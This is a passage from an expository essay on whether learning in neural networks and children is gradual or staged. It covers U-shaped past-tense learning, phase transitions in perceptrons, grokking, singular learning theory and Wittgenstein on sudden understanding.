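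The network starts with only inputs and outputs, and the algorithm trains the connections between them. When the error stops falling, the algorithm freezes those connections and trains a pool of candidate hidden units. Each candidate learns to be most active on the problems where the network's error is largest (or on those where it is smallest). The algorithm then adds the best candidate to the network permanently and resumes training the outputs. The team regard adding a unit as a qualitative change and adjusting connections as a quantitative one. Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) mention a related argument that such networks can learn to represent ideas they could not represent at the start.

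A network's answers may still improve gradually after it gains a new unit, because it has to adjust the connections from that unit to the outputs.

Shultz and colleagues report that their networks fitted the children's data better than earlier models did. However, 90% of the training problems had equal distances, and without this strong bias the networks skipped the first two stages. Adding units was therefore not enough to produce the stages in the right order. The order also depended on the training problems, as it probably did in McClelland's model.

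In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (2007), Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues reran cascade-correlation networks and used a statistical method to group the networks' answers by the rule they followed. They concluded that the networks never learned to multiply weight by distance (Rule IV) and sometimes followed rules nobody had seen in children. Schapiro and McClelland distrust this method because it assumes that learners fall into separate groups, and because the results can depend on the researcher's choices. But a network's failure to learn Rule IV doesn't depend on who is right about the method. That failure may not be strong evidence against these models, since only a minority of adolescents and adults use the rule, perhaps by multiplying deliberately.

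### Went, goed, went

Children's grammar can get worse before it gets better, which is a different kind of evidence for stages. A child may say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The usual explanation was that the child first memorises "went", then discovers the rule of adding "-ed" and applies it too widely, and finally learns the exceptions.

Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, tried to get the same result from a network without giving it any rule. Their network turned the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense through a single layer of adjustable connections. They first trained it on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular. The network had been doing well on the irregular verbs, but it now began adding "-ed" to them and recovered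 only slowly. All the verbs used the same connections, so hundreds of regular verbs could temporarily outweigh what the network had learned about irregular ones such as "go".

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the researchers had caused the dip themselves. When the researchers added the new verbs, the share of irregular verbs in the training set fell from 80% to 20% in a single step. Pinker and Prince argued that children's experience of verbs shows no such change at the age when they start saying "goed". The objection is strong because the researchers had claimed that ordinary learning produces the stages, but the training schedule determined when the stages occurred.

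Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman replied in the early 1990s with networks that had a hidden layer and learned artificial verbs. In one study, the set of verbs stayed the same, yet the network still got individual verbs right, then wrong, then right again, at different times for different verbs. In another, the vocabulary grew gradually from 20 verbs, and errors appeared as it grew. Gary Marcus answered in 1995 that the errors in the second study began only after an abrupt change in the training schedule.

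Training on a fixed vocabulary is therefore the better reply to Pinker and Prince. It shows that a network can get worse at particular verbs while its training data stay the same, though this doesn't mean children's errors have the same cause. Scattered errors also match children's speech better than a general collapse would, because even if children go through a stage of saying "goed", they still say "went" most of the time. In 1992, Marcus and colleagues examined more than 11,000 irregular past tenses in the recorded speech of 83 children, and typically about 2.5% were errors like "goed".

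### Rules and exceptions in people and networks

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and networks on the same task. The team asked 207 people to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in their wings, antennae and body pattern, with two versions of each, making eight bugs in all. One feature was enough to sort six of them correctly, and the other two were exceptions. Each person did 240 trials and learned after every answer whether it was correct. The team trained a small network on each person's exact sequence.

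For some people, exceptions made up a quarter of the trials in every block. In the first 48 trials, these people got only 44% of exceptions right, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have found the rule and applied it to every bug. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44%, at around trial 70, and later recovered. This supports Plunkett and Marchman's point that a dip can occur without a change in the input. But it reproduces only half of "went, goed, went", because neither people nor networks began by getting the exceptions right.

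For two other groups, the mixture changed during training. One group saw no exceptions at first, and by the end half of the trials were exceptions. The other group saw the reverse. The table shows how many had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test:

| Order of teaching | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first, with more exceptions later | 65% | 51% |
| Same mixture throughout | 44% | 41% |
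| Many exceptions first, with fewer later | 19% | 29% |

Teaching the rule first made the networks' early dip much deeper, with accuracy on exceptions falling to 22%, but more networks eventually learned the exceptions. Rubruck and colleagues' explanation is that as a network learns the rule, its hidden units almost stop responding to the features the rule ignores, which makes those features hard to learn about later. A growing number of exceptions pushes the network to separate those features again.

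The team tested this explanation on another 1,027 people. If the benefit comes from undoing too simple a solution, it should be larger for people already in the habit of using one feature. The researchers had half the participants practice sorting by one feature and the other half practice combining two. After practice with one feature, teaching the rule first raised the share of people who learned the exceptions from 42% to 79%. After practice with two, the increase was from 51% to 73%.

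The close match between people and networks is less impressive than it looks, because the team chose the networks' learning rate and noise to fit people's average accuracy. They also made the networks answer randomly on some trials to imitate lapses of attention. The benefit of teaching the rule first doesn't depend much on the learning rate or noise, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations they tried. The study doesn't show how suddenly anyone learned, because the team identified only one strategy for each block of 48 trials. A person could have changed strategy within a single trial or over several dozen.

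### Why broad distinctions come first

These simulations show that networks can behave as if they had stages, but not exactly why. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network simple enough to solve completely. It receives an item, such as a canary, and has to predict its properties, such as whether it can fly. The network has two layers of connections and is linear, meaning each unit only multiplies its inputs by the connection strengths and adds up the results.

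They split the data into patterns with a standard technique, the singular value decomposition. A pattern links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties, such as animals that move against plants with roots. Each has a strength, s, which is larger when the pattern accounts for more of the data. If training starts from small random connections and takes small steps, the network learns a pattern along an S-shaped curve:

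a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is how much of the pattern the network has learned at time t, a₀ is the small amount it starts with, and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns stronger patterns first.

Consider four items, based on an example in the paper: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The decomposition gives a strength of 2.65 to what all four have in common, 1.73 to the contrast between animals and plants, and 1 to the contrast between the canary and the salmon. With a₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

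| Time (in units of τ) | Common to all four | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon | Prediction that a salmon can fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

The network separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon. At time 3, it has learned almost all of the broad distinction but less than a third of the fine one.

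The last column shows a false belief that comes and goes. A value of 1 means that salmon can fly and 0 means that they can't. The training data always give 0, but when the network has learned that a salmon is an animal and can't yet tell it from a canary, the value rises partway toward 1 because canaries can fly. Saxe's team compare this to children who say that worms have bones, though nobody has taught them so. The error rises and falls even though the data never change, the same basic shape as the dip in the exceptions experiment and the U-shaped scores of some larger language models.

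The second layer is essential to this result. In a network with one layer, every pattern grows as

b(t) = s × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

if it starts from zero. This reaches half its final value at t = 0.69τ whatever the strength, so the network learns broad and fine distinctions together, and its prediction that a salmon can fly never leaves zero. With two layers, what the network has learned is the product of two sets of connections, and each set grows faster as the other gets stronger, much as the weights and gates did in the networks of Löwe and colleagues. This doesn't mean that Rumelhart and McClelland's single layer could never have shown a dip with a fixed set of verbs. The proof assumes that different items have unrelated inputs, whereas verbs that sound alike share many of theirs.

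Saxe's team also prove that the rise can become "arbitrarily sharp" as the starting connections get smaller, but only relative to the flat period before it. For a pattern of strength 1, going from 10% learned to 90% always takes 2.2τ. Reaching 10% takes 2.4τ with a₀ = 0.001 and 5.8τ with a₀ = 0.000001. Weaker starting connections therefore make the curve look more like a jump by lengthening the flat part, without speeding up the learning itself. Many such curves can also add up to a smooth total, as in the account of language-model loss by Michaud and colleagues.

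The network's learning order matches some research on infants, who seem to distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. Names seem to be an exception, because people learn words such as "bird" more easily than "animal" or "robin". Saxe's team reply that naming develops later, and that a middle level can be the strongest pattern if its categories differ enough from one another. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test on children, because the order it predicts depends on the statistics of their experience, which nobody has fully measured.

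Real networks aren't linear, so the formula doesn't apply to them exactly. Saxe's team show that an earlier non-linear network, trained on plants and animals, went through the same sequence. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then birds from fish, and finally individual species from each other. *Neural networks* (2023), a review of the theory of deep learning, finds that linear networks reproduce much of this development in outline, though matching the outline is a looser test than predicting when a particular child will stop believing that worms have bones.

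## Are these jumps phase transitions in the physicist's sense?

The learning curves that Saxe and colleagues derived can look arbitrarily sharp, but only because the flat stretch before the rise gets longer. Physicists have a stricter test for a phase transition, which requires the change to get sharper as the system itself gets larger.

### What physicists require

When water boils at 100 °C, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that someone outside the system can vary, and 100 °C is its critical value. Density is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases.

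Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, point out that the laws of physics are typically smooth, so phase transitions occur only in very large systems. A made-up example shows how size creates a jump. Suppose a system of n units can be in one of two states, and the probability of the second state is

1 / (1 + e^(−nx))

where x is the control parameter. As x rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the probability goes from 48% to 52% with 10 units, from 27% to 73% with 100, and from 0.005% to 99.995% with 1,000. Each curve is smooth, but the curves get closer and closer to a step.

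Boiling is a first-order transition. At the critical value, a different phase becomes more favourable than the current one, so the order parameter jumps. The old phase can persist for a while past that point, as when pure water stays liquid below 0 °C. This causes hysteresis, one of the catastrophe flags that psychologists looked for in children.

In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump. Iron becomes magnetic this way as it cools below about 770 °C. Near the critical value, random fluctuations become very large, and the change in the order parameter's slope is perfectly sharp only in an infinite system. So even a true phase transition in learning needn't involve a jump in ability.

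### A perceptron that suddenly finds the rule

The classic example of a first-order transition in learning is a perceptron, a network with one layer of weights. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total. In this version, every weight is either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron labels αN random inputs, and a "student" has to find weights that give the same labels. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight. The order parameter is the overlap between student and teacher:

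R = (weights that agree − weights that differ) / N

A random student has an overlap near 0, and a perfect one has an overlap of 1. In 1990, Géza Györgyi described a first-order transition to perfect generalisation in such networks. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, also found that the error can drop abruptly to zero when the weights are discrete.

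Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, explain the jump by counting the students that fit all the examples. The number of students at overlap R is roughly e^(NH), where

H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

and q = (1 − R)/2 is the share of weights that differ from the teacher's. Such a student disagrees with the teacher on a share ε = arccos(R)/π of new inputs, so it fits all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying the two gives

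average number of survivors at overlap R ≈ e^(N × [H + α ln(1 − ε)])

If the expression in square brackets is positive, the number of survivors grows exponentially with N. If it is negative, the number shrinks towards zero. These are its values for three amounts of data:

| Overlap R | Error on new inputs | α = 1 | α = 1.4 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.277 | −0.347 |
| 0.4 | 37% | 0.150 | −0.034 | −0.080 |
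| 0.7 | 25% | 0.131 | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.044 | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| 1 (the teacher) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last students to disappear, at α = 1.448, have an overlap of about 0.7. Beyond that, only the teacher's own weights fit every example. With 1,000 weights, an average of about 42,000 students with exactly 850 correct weights survive 1,400 examples, but after 1,500 examples the average is about 0.00000001. *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Lyuu and Rivin, 1992) gives a more precise threshold of 1.44797 and includes numerical calculations for networks with up to about a million weights.

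The jump is possible because no other student comes very close to the teacher. Changing one of 1,000 weights changes the answer to about 2% of inputs, and 1,448 examples would almost certainly include some of those inputs. A continuous weight can be wrong by an arbitrarily small amount, so some slightly wrong students always fit the examples, and adding examples leaves only those closer to the teacher. For continuous weights and a smooth training error, Sompolinsky and colleagues found that the error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

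### The average number of survivors and the typical number

The real jump comes earlier than 1.448 because a few rare sets of examples can inflate the average number of survivors. Suppose one set of examples in a million leaves a billion students, and every other set leaves only the teacher. The average number of wrong students is then about 1,000, even though almost every set leaves none.

Physicists estimate the typical number of students that fit the examples with the replica method, which lowers the threshold to about 1.245. Haussler and colleagues note that the method relies on a mathematical step that nobody had rigorously justified. However, the result agrees with computer searches that checked every possible student in networks with up to 32 weights. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) later put the jump at about 1.249. According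 to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit the examples below the threshold, while above it the teacher is typically the only one that does.

### Finding the solution is another matter

The threshold tells us when the examples contain enough information to identify the teacher. A training method may still fail to find it. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a version with so much noise in training that the calculation becomes simple. The student settles where this quantity, a form of free energy, is lowest:

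αβε − H

where β is small when the noise is strong. The first term favours low error, and the second favours overlaps that many students share. Perfect overlap is always a minimum, but until αβ reaches 1.69, a minimum with poor overlap is lower. The poor minimum doesn't vanish until αβ reaches 2.08. Between these values, a student can stay stuck in the poor state even though the perfect one is more favourable.

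The noiseless perceptron has a similar gap. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022) puts the jump at 1.245 but reports that poor generalisation can persist until 1.492. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions* left open whether any efficient algorithm can reach perfect generalisation just above the threshold. A network could therefore improve suddenly late in training even though the examples had favoured the right solution from the start.

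The training method can change the kind of transition. *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* also tested a method that adjusts continuous parameters instead of flipping the binary weights directly. With this method, the transition became continuous and occurred at about 1.7 examples per weight, and the stretch of persistent poor generalisation disappeared.

Learning can also jump when the weights are continuous. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) reports that this can happen in a perceptron whose output depends periodically on the weighted sum of its inputs, if the dependence is strong enough.

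A sudden gain may also depend as much on the rule being learned as on the network learning it. Haussler and colleagues consider a learner that knows the answer is "yes" whenever certain features are all present, but doesn't know which features count. If the true answer is always "yes", each example rules out about half of the remaining features, so 1,024 features take about ten examples and a million take about 20. The final drop in error takes only a few examples in both cases, so with more features it is sharper relative to the time before it. But if the true answer is always "no", the same learner improves gradually.

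### Grokking as a first-order transition

Rubin and colleagues extend the theory to networks with a hidden layer. In one model, the teacher takes a weighted sum of the inputs, and its answer depends on both the sum and its cube. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and the teacher's. They train each network with added noise until its statistics stop changing, then compare networks with different amounts of noise, data or hidden units.

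The location of the transition depends on a single combination of these quantities:

u = n²a / (s²dN)

Here n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden units, and s the noise strength, while a sets the size of the output weights. Below a critical value of about 30.2, every hidden unit has an overlap near zero. Above it, some units jump to an overlap near 1 or −1. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and a = 8/700, the formula predicts a transition at a noise strength of 0.18. In experiments with 200 trained networks at each scale, the transition occurred at about that value and was sharper at larger scales.

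Just past the transition, some hidden units have learned the teacher's rule and others have not. Rubin and colleagues compare the units that have learned it to droplets of water forming in vapour. As the noise falls, more units learn the rule, until all of them have. In their calculation for addition modulo 401, this mixed phase lasts from a noise strength of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and the network's error falls by only 30% over that range. A first-order transition in the hidden units can therefore appear as a gradual improvement in the network's answers.

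This is good evidence that a network can have a first-order transition in what it learns, but weaker evidence about the delay in grokking, because the theory describes networks that have finished training. Its approximation also removes the difference between seen and unseen examples, although the researchers report the same changes in features with limited data, where that difference exists. Like the theory of efficient circuits, this theory helps explain why a network ends up with the general solution, but not why it takes so long to get there.

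### From position to meaning

Attention can change in a similar way. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) studies a single attention layer that learns to mix the tokens of a sentence as a teacher model does. The teacher's mixing depends on both the tokens' positions and their contents. The layer can imitate it by choosing tokens according to their position or their meaning.

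The control parameter is the number of training sentences divided by the number of dimensions in each token's representation. As this ratio rises past a critical value, the solution with the lowest training loss switches from the one based on position to the one based on meaning. With enough data, the attention layer also does better than a simpler model that can use only position.

As in Rubin's work, there are two solutions, and which one is better changes. The team calculated which solution has the lowest loss, but training could still end in the other. In a separate counting task, they found several solutions, each in its own valley in the loss, so a network that reaches one may stay there.

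The calculation also requires the numbers of sentences and dimensions to grow to infinity together. Cui and colleagues say that such theories usually match simulations of moderate size closely, and that mathematicians have proved that perceptrons have true phase transitions. They add that it is hard to say the same of ordinary language models because nobody has a tractable way to define one in the limit of infinite size.

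### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, also offers an account of how one solution can replace another. It starts from the fact that a network can compute exactly the same function with different weights. In the small networks of Löwe and colleagues, for example, only the product of a weight and its gate affects the answer, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the answer unchanged.

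The local learning coefficient measures how much room there is around a solution. Consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within δ of the solution's loss, and let V(δ) be the volume they occupy. As δ shrinks,

V(δ) ∝ δ^λ

apart from possible logarithmic factors, and λ is the coefficient. Suppose there is only one weight, w. If the loss near its minimum is w², the weights within δ span a width of 2 × δ^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2 × δ^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. For δ = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. A lower coefficient therefore means a roomier solution, which the theory treats as simpler. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2, while neural networks usually have lower ones.

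The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weights and gives more probability to those that explain the examples better. After n examples, the probability of the region around a solution with average loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) × n^(−λ)

The first factor favours accuracy and the second favours simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another but a coefficient 10 lower. After 8,700 examples, the simpler solution is about 40 times as probable as the more accurate one, but after 9,500 the more accurate one is about 30 times as probable as the simpler one. The learner switches solutions within a fairly narrow range of sample sizes, even though the evidence builds up steadily.

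Grokking doesn't match this example well, because the memorised solution and the general one both fit the training data. If the general one is simpler, a Bayesian learner should favour it from the start, so the delay must come from how networks are trained. Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible weights and can stay near one solution long after another has become more probable.

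Researchers can also estimate the local learning coefficient at successive checkpoints. A sudden change in the estimate may reveal that the network's internal structure has changed, even if the loss curve looks smooth. But this measurement can't identify a phase transition by itself, because a sudden change in one network doesn't show that the change would become sharper in larger ones.

### Does grokking get sharper in larger systems?

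Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this question most directly in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They used finite-size scaling, a method physicists use to infer how an infinite system would behave from a series of finite ones. They used p, the modulus in modular addition, as their measure of size and kept the transformer the same throughout. They argue that making the network wider or deeper would change the kind of learner as well as its size.

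The control parameter was the share of the addition table used for training. For the order parameter, the team measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions:

m = log(variation along the five main directions / variation along all the others)

The experiment used 50 networks with different seeds for each combination of 13 prime moduli, from 53 to 251, and ten shares of the data used for training. It was then repeated for addition with six moduli, from 149 to 397, and 11 training shares between 36% and 46%.

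The rise in m did become steeper as p increased. The team next calculated a quantity based on the Binder cumulant, which describes how m varies between runs:

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) / (3 × (average of m²)²)

Near a phase transition, curves of U for different system sizes should cross at the same value of the control parameter. Here they crossed at a training share of about 39% in the first experiment and 42% in the second. The spread of the crossing points narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

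The last test measured how much m varied between seeds. The peak of this variation should keep growing as a power of p in a continuous phase transition, but level off if the change stays smooth even in an infinite system. The power law fitted better, by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. If the fit used one peak for each of the six moduli, this gap means that the squared errors were about 16 times as large for the curve that levels off as for the power law.

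These results rule out the simplest kind of smooth change fairly convincingly, but the team compared the power law with only one curve that levels off. The largest modulus was only about seven times the smallest, so other smooth curves could keep rising over that range and level off later. Because the network's size was fixed, a much larger modulus might also exceed what the network can learn.

The team couldn't determine whether the transition was first-order or continuous. In the first experiment, the lowest values of U were weak evidence for a continuous one. In the second, U became negative for the two largest moduli. This can happen in a first-order transition, but also when a few runs score much higher than the rest. For example, if one run in ten has m = 1 and the others m = 0, U is −2.3. A first-order transition should also produce two clusters of runs, but the team found only one.

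Each value of m came from the end of training, so the sharpening shows how the final network depends on the amount of data, not whether any single network changes suddenly as it trains. Training also stopped after at most 40,000 steps. Power and colleagues found that networks with less data take much longer to generalise, so some runs near the boundary may not have had enough time. Longer training might move the boundary or change its shape.

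Other researchers use the term more loosely. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, trained networks of eight sizes on XOR, a task with only four possible inputs, and used the same four for training and testing. Wang measured how far a disturbance in the training updates would spread, and how this grew with network size. The exponent rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. It passed 1, the value for random updates, but it did so continuously. Passing a reference value isn't enough for a phase transition, and with no unseen examples the main experiment can't show delayed generalisation either. (Wang cites a companion study that found the same rise in modular addition, with separate test examples.)

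### Slow relaxation like that of a glass

Grokking may be slow for a reason that involves no phase transition. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a network that has memorised its examples is in a state similar to a glass. A glass can form when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise, leaving its particles stuck in a disordered arrangement that changes only very slowly.

According to Leon's summary, Zhang's team treat the weights as particles and the training loss as energy. They estimate the entropy of different outcomes, which measures how many settings of the weights produce them. Training quickly reaches a memorised solution with low entropy, then drifts slowly towards general solutions with higher entropy. The team found no entropy barrier between the two, meaning the network doesn't have to pass through a region with fewer possible settings on the way. They argue that this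 rules out a strict first-order transition. They also designed a training method that removed most of the delay without constraining the size of the weights.

The success of that method supports the idea that the delay comes from how the network is trained. It is less decisive evidence against a phase transition that occurs as the amount of data changes. Bi and colleagues reply that a general slowdown doesn't naturally explain why their curves cross at a shared point and sharpen with size. But the two groups studied different things. One studied how a network moves between solutions over time, and the other studied where it ends up with different amounts of data. A network could have a real transition in its final state and still approach that state slowly, as a glass does.

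### Two phases in a language model

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim of a phase transition in an ordinary language model. It describes each layer's representation of a document with two numbers, one for how easily the document can be told apart from others and one for how many directions its tokens vary along. These numbers trace a path on a graph as the document passes through the layers.

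In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered the same central region and stayed there. In 156 untrained networks, most paths drifted towards one of two outer regions, either one where the tokens of a document become nearly identical or one where documents become hard to distinguish.

The team then followed Pythia-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, through 19 checkpoints. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer representations in the central region rose from almost zero to the vast majority. Over the same interval, a representation's path from one layer to the next stopped depending on its previous direction. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition with training time as the control parameter.

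Something in the model clearly changed quickly, since 256 steps are less than 0.2% of its 143,000-step run. But the share of documents in the central region, like an exact-match score, can jump even if every document moves steadily towards the region's boundary. The change in how one layer's movement depends on the previous layer's is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many documents have crossed a boundary. A third measure, of how quickly neighbouring paths converge, showed no jump. The deep layers were also already in the central region at step 0, although their paths were only passing through it.

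The larger problem is that the team followed only one model through training, so the study can't show whether the change is sharper in larger models. Researchers could test this on other sizes of Pythia, but they would need checkpoints between steps 256 and 512 to tell how sudden the change is.

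## Is a sudden gain in generalisation a sudden gain in understanding?

A proof that grokking is a true phase transition would show that something measurable in the network, such as the concentration of its activity in a few directions, changes abruptly. It would not settle whether the network suddenly understood addition. That depends on what understanding is and whether it can arrive at a particular moment.

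### "Now I can go on"

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein examines such a moment in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another looks for the rule, then suddenly exclaims, "Now I can go on!"

At that moment, the watcher may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or found the series familiar. Wittgenstein argues that none of these is the understanding itself, because a formula can occur to someone who doesn't understand it. The exclamation is justified by the circumstances, such as having learned algebra and used similar formulas before.

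He doesn't deny that people suddenly know how to go on. But he compares the exclamation to a signal, and says we judge whether it was right by what the person does next. Even a long run of correct answers may not settle the matter. In another of his examples, a pupil learns to count in twos and does it correctly up to 1,000, but then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The pupil thinks this is going on in the same way. (For addition modulo 113, researchers can avoid this problem by checking all 12,769 sums.)

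*On Certainty* (2025 edition), a collection of Wittgenstein's notes from the last year and a half of his life, describes a slower process. In section 141, he writes that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions, and "light dawns gradually over the whole". Bakhurst (2015), in *Training, Transformation and Education*, applies the phrase to a child's growing grasp of meaning. The two descriptions are compatible, since someone who has spent years learning algebra can then grasp a series in a flash.

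### A mechanism, a web or a convention?

One view is that understanding a subject means having a compact, general mechanism for it. Such a mechanism explains why a learner succeeds on new cases. The circuit that adds with waves, for example, uses the same few frequencies for every sum. If the subject is narrow, there is little to learn, so a learner could come to understand it quickly.

Wittgenstein gives this view some support. He imagines a machine that turns written marks into sounds, much as a pianola plays music from a paper roll. He says we could name the first word it read by finding out when the right parts were connected.

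But a mechanism may not be enough for understanding. Calculators don't seem to understand mathematics, even though they contain many efficient procedures. Krakauer and colleagues point out that calculators can't draw analogies between these procedures or adapt them to new kinds of problem.

A second view is that understanding is a set of connected abilities. Someone who understands addition can also undo it by subtracting, use it to count change and spot an impossible answer. This explains why the watcher's knowledge of algebra matters, and why a calculator seems to lack something. It also suggests that understanding grows gradually even if each ability arrives suddenly, just as many sudden gains produce a smooth loss curve in the quantisation model. If every ability is linked to every other, the tenth adds 9 of the resulting 45 links, or 20%, while the hundredth adds 99 of 4,950, or 2%.

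However, a web of abilities can also become connected quickly. If 1,000 abilities have 250 links between random pairs, the largest connected group usually contains only a percent or two of them. With 1,000 links, it contains about 80%, and the rapid growth starts at around 500. Links between real abilities are unlikely to be random, but the example shows that adding links steadily doesn't guarantee steady growth in what a learner can connect.

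On a third view, understanding is a matter of degree, and people choose how high a degree counts as understanding. Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to read aloud. When the pupil gets an early word right, the teacher calls it an accident, but later says, "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first unless we choose a definition, such as the first of 50 words in a row that he reads correctly.

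The date on which a pupil learns to read depends on how we define reading. If the pupil gets each word right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance of reading ten words in a row correctly is 35%, and the chance for 50 words is 0.5%. At 99% accuracy per word, those chances are 90% and 61%. A teacher who requires ten correct words in a row will usually pass the pupil sooner than one who requires 50.

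This is a good explanation of why there may be no exact moment when understanding begins, but it doesn't show that understanding grows slowly. The temperature can drop ten degrees in an hour, even though the line between warm and cold weather is a convention too.

Which view fits a network best depends partly on whether the network is more like the pupil or the pianola. Wittgenstein says that the concept of reading, when applied to the pupil, has nothing to do with any mechanism, and he questions why we feel sure that a "reading connexion" must form in the brain. Researchers can look for such a connection in a small network. In a network trained on modular addition, the circuit they found had started to form long before the score jumped, so even if understanding is a mechanism, it need not arrive all at once.

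### A delay that depends on the pass mark

Accuracy can rise after a long delay without a change of mechanism. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed this with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. A "teacher" multiplies each of 1,000 random numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A "student" of the same form starts with the wrong weights and learns from about 1,100 of the teacher's answers. The loss is the average squared error.

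Because the answers can be any number, the student is never exactly right. The researchers therefore count an answer as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance, ε. The errors follow a bell curve, so a loss of L gives

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L))

where erf is a standard function for areas under a bell curve. Accuracy is 8% when the loss is 100 times the tolerance, 25% at ten times, 68% when they are equal, and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the tolerance.

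The loss on new examples falls more slowly than the training loss. With barely more examples than inputs, the training examples hardly vary along some directions. Errors along these directions cost the student little in training, so it corrects them slowly, but they count fully on new examples. In the long run,

loss on new examples ≈ training loss / (1 − √λ)²

where λ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If λ is 0.9, the loss on new examples ends up about 380 times as large. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.001, its formulas give roughly these results:

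| Training step | Training loss | Training accuracy | Loss on new examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 66% | 0.051 | 11% |
| 2,500 | 0.00023 | 96% | 0.021 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.000013 | 100% | 0.0025 | 47% |
| 23,000 | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.00025 | 96% |

The student does very well on its training examples by step 2,500, but doesn't do as well on new ones until about step 23,000, when it reaches 95% accuracy on them. Yet its loss on new examples falls the whole time, and nothing special happens to the student when that loss passes the threshold. If the tolerance were ten times as large, the student would reach 95% accuracy on new examples at about step 10,000.

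Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy, and that the student never switches from memorisation to understanding. The subtitle's claim that the model groks "without Understanding" is slightly misleading. The student ends up with almost exactly the teacher's rule, so on the mechanism view it arguably does come to understand its tiny subject, though gradually.

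This shows that a late rise in accuracy need not mean a sudden gain in understanding, but it doesn't show that nothing changes in other networks that grok. In modular addition, the answer is one of a fixed set of symbols, so accuracy doesn't depend on a chosen tolerance, and researchers have watched one mechanism replace another. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reported similar delays in linear models and in Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves), and showed that adding irrelevant inputs could lengthen the delay.

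A linear model can also show a delay without a tolerance. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, studied one that sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary, so an answer is right if the point is on the correct side. The ideal boundary passes through the origin, and the learned one is at a distance

|b| / ‖w‖

from it, where b is an adjustable offset and ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary have the most influence. If most of them belong to one class, they push b away from zero and the boundary gets worse, which the researchers call unlearning.

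The offset then settles while the weights keep growing, so the boundary moves back towards the ideal. But the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the boundary's distance from the ideal can take a million steps instead of a thousand. The delay is real, but the recovery is extremely slow. Vedantam and colleagues divide training into three phases but say that the transitions between them are gradual.

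### A simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues, who define emergence by a simpler description and not by a jump, would judge these cases by whether a new organisation has formed inside the network. They list five possible signs and expect at least some of them to be present:

- a new organisation that appears as the system grows
- a rapid change to a new organisation
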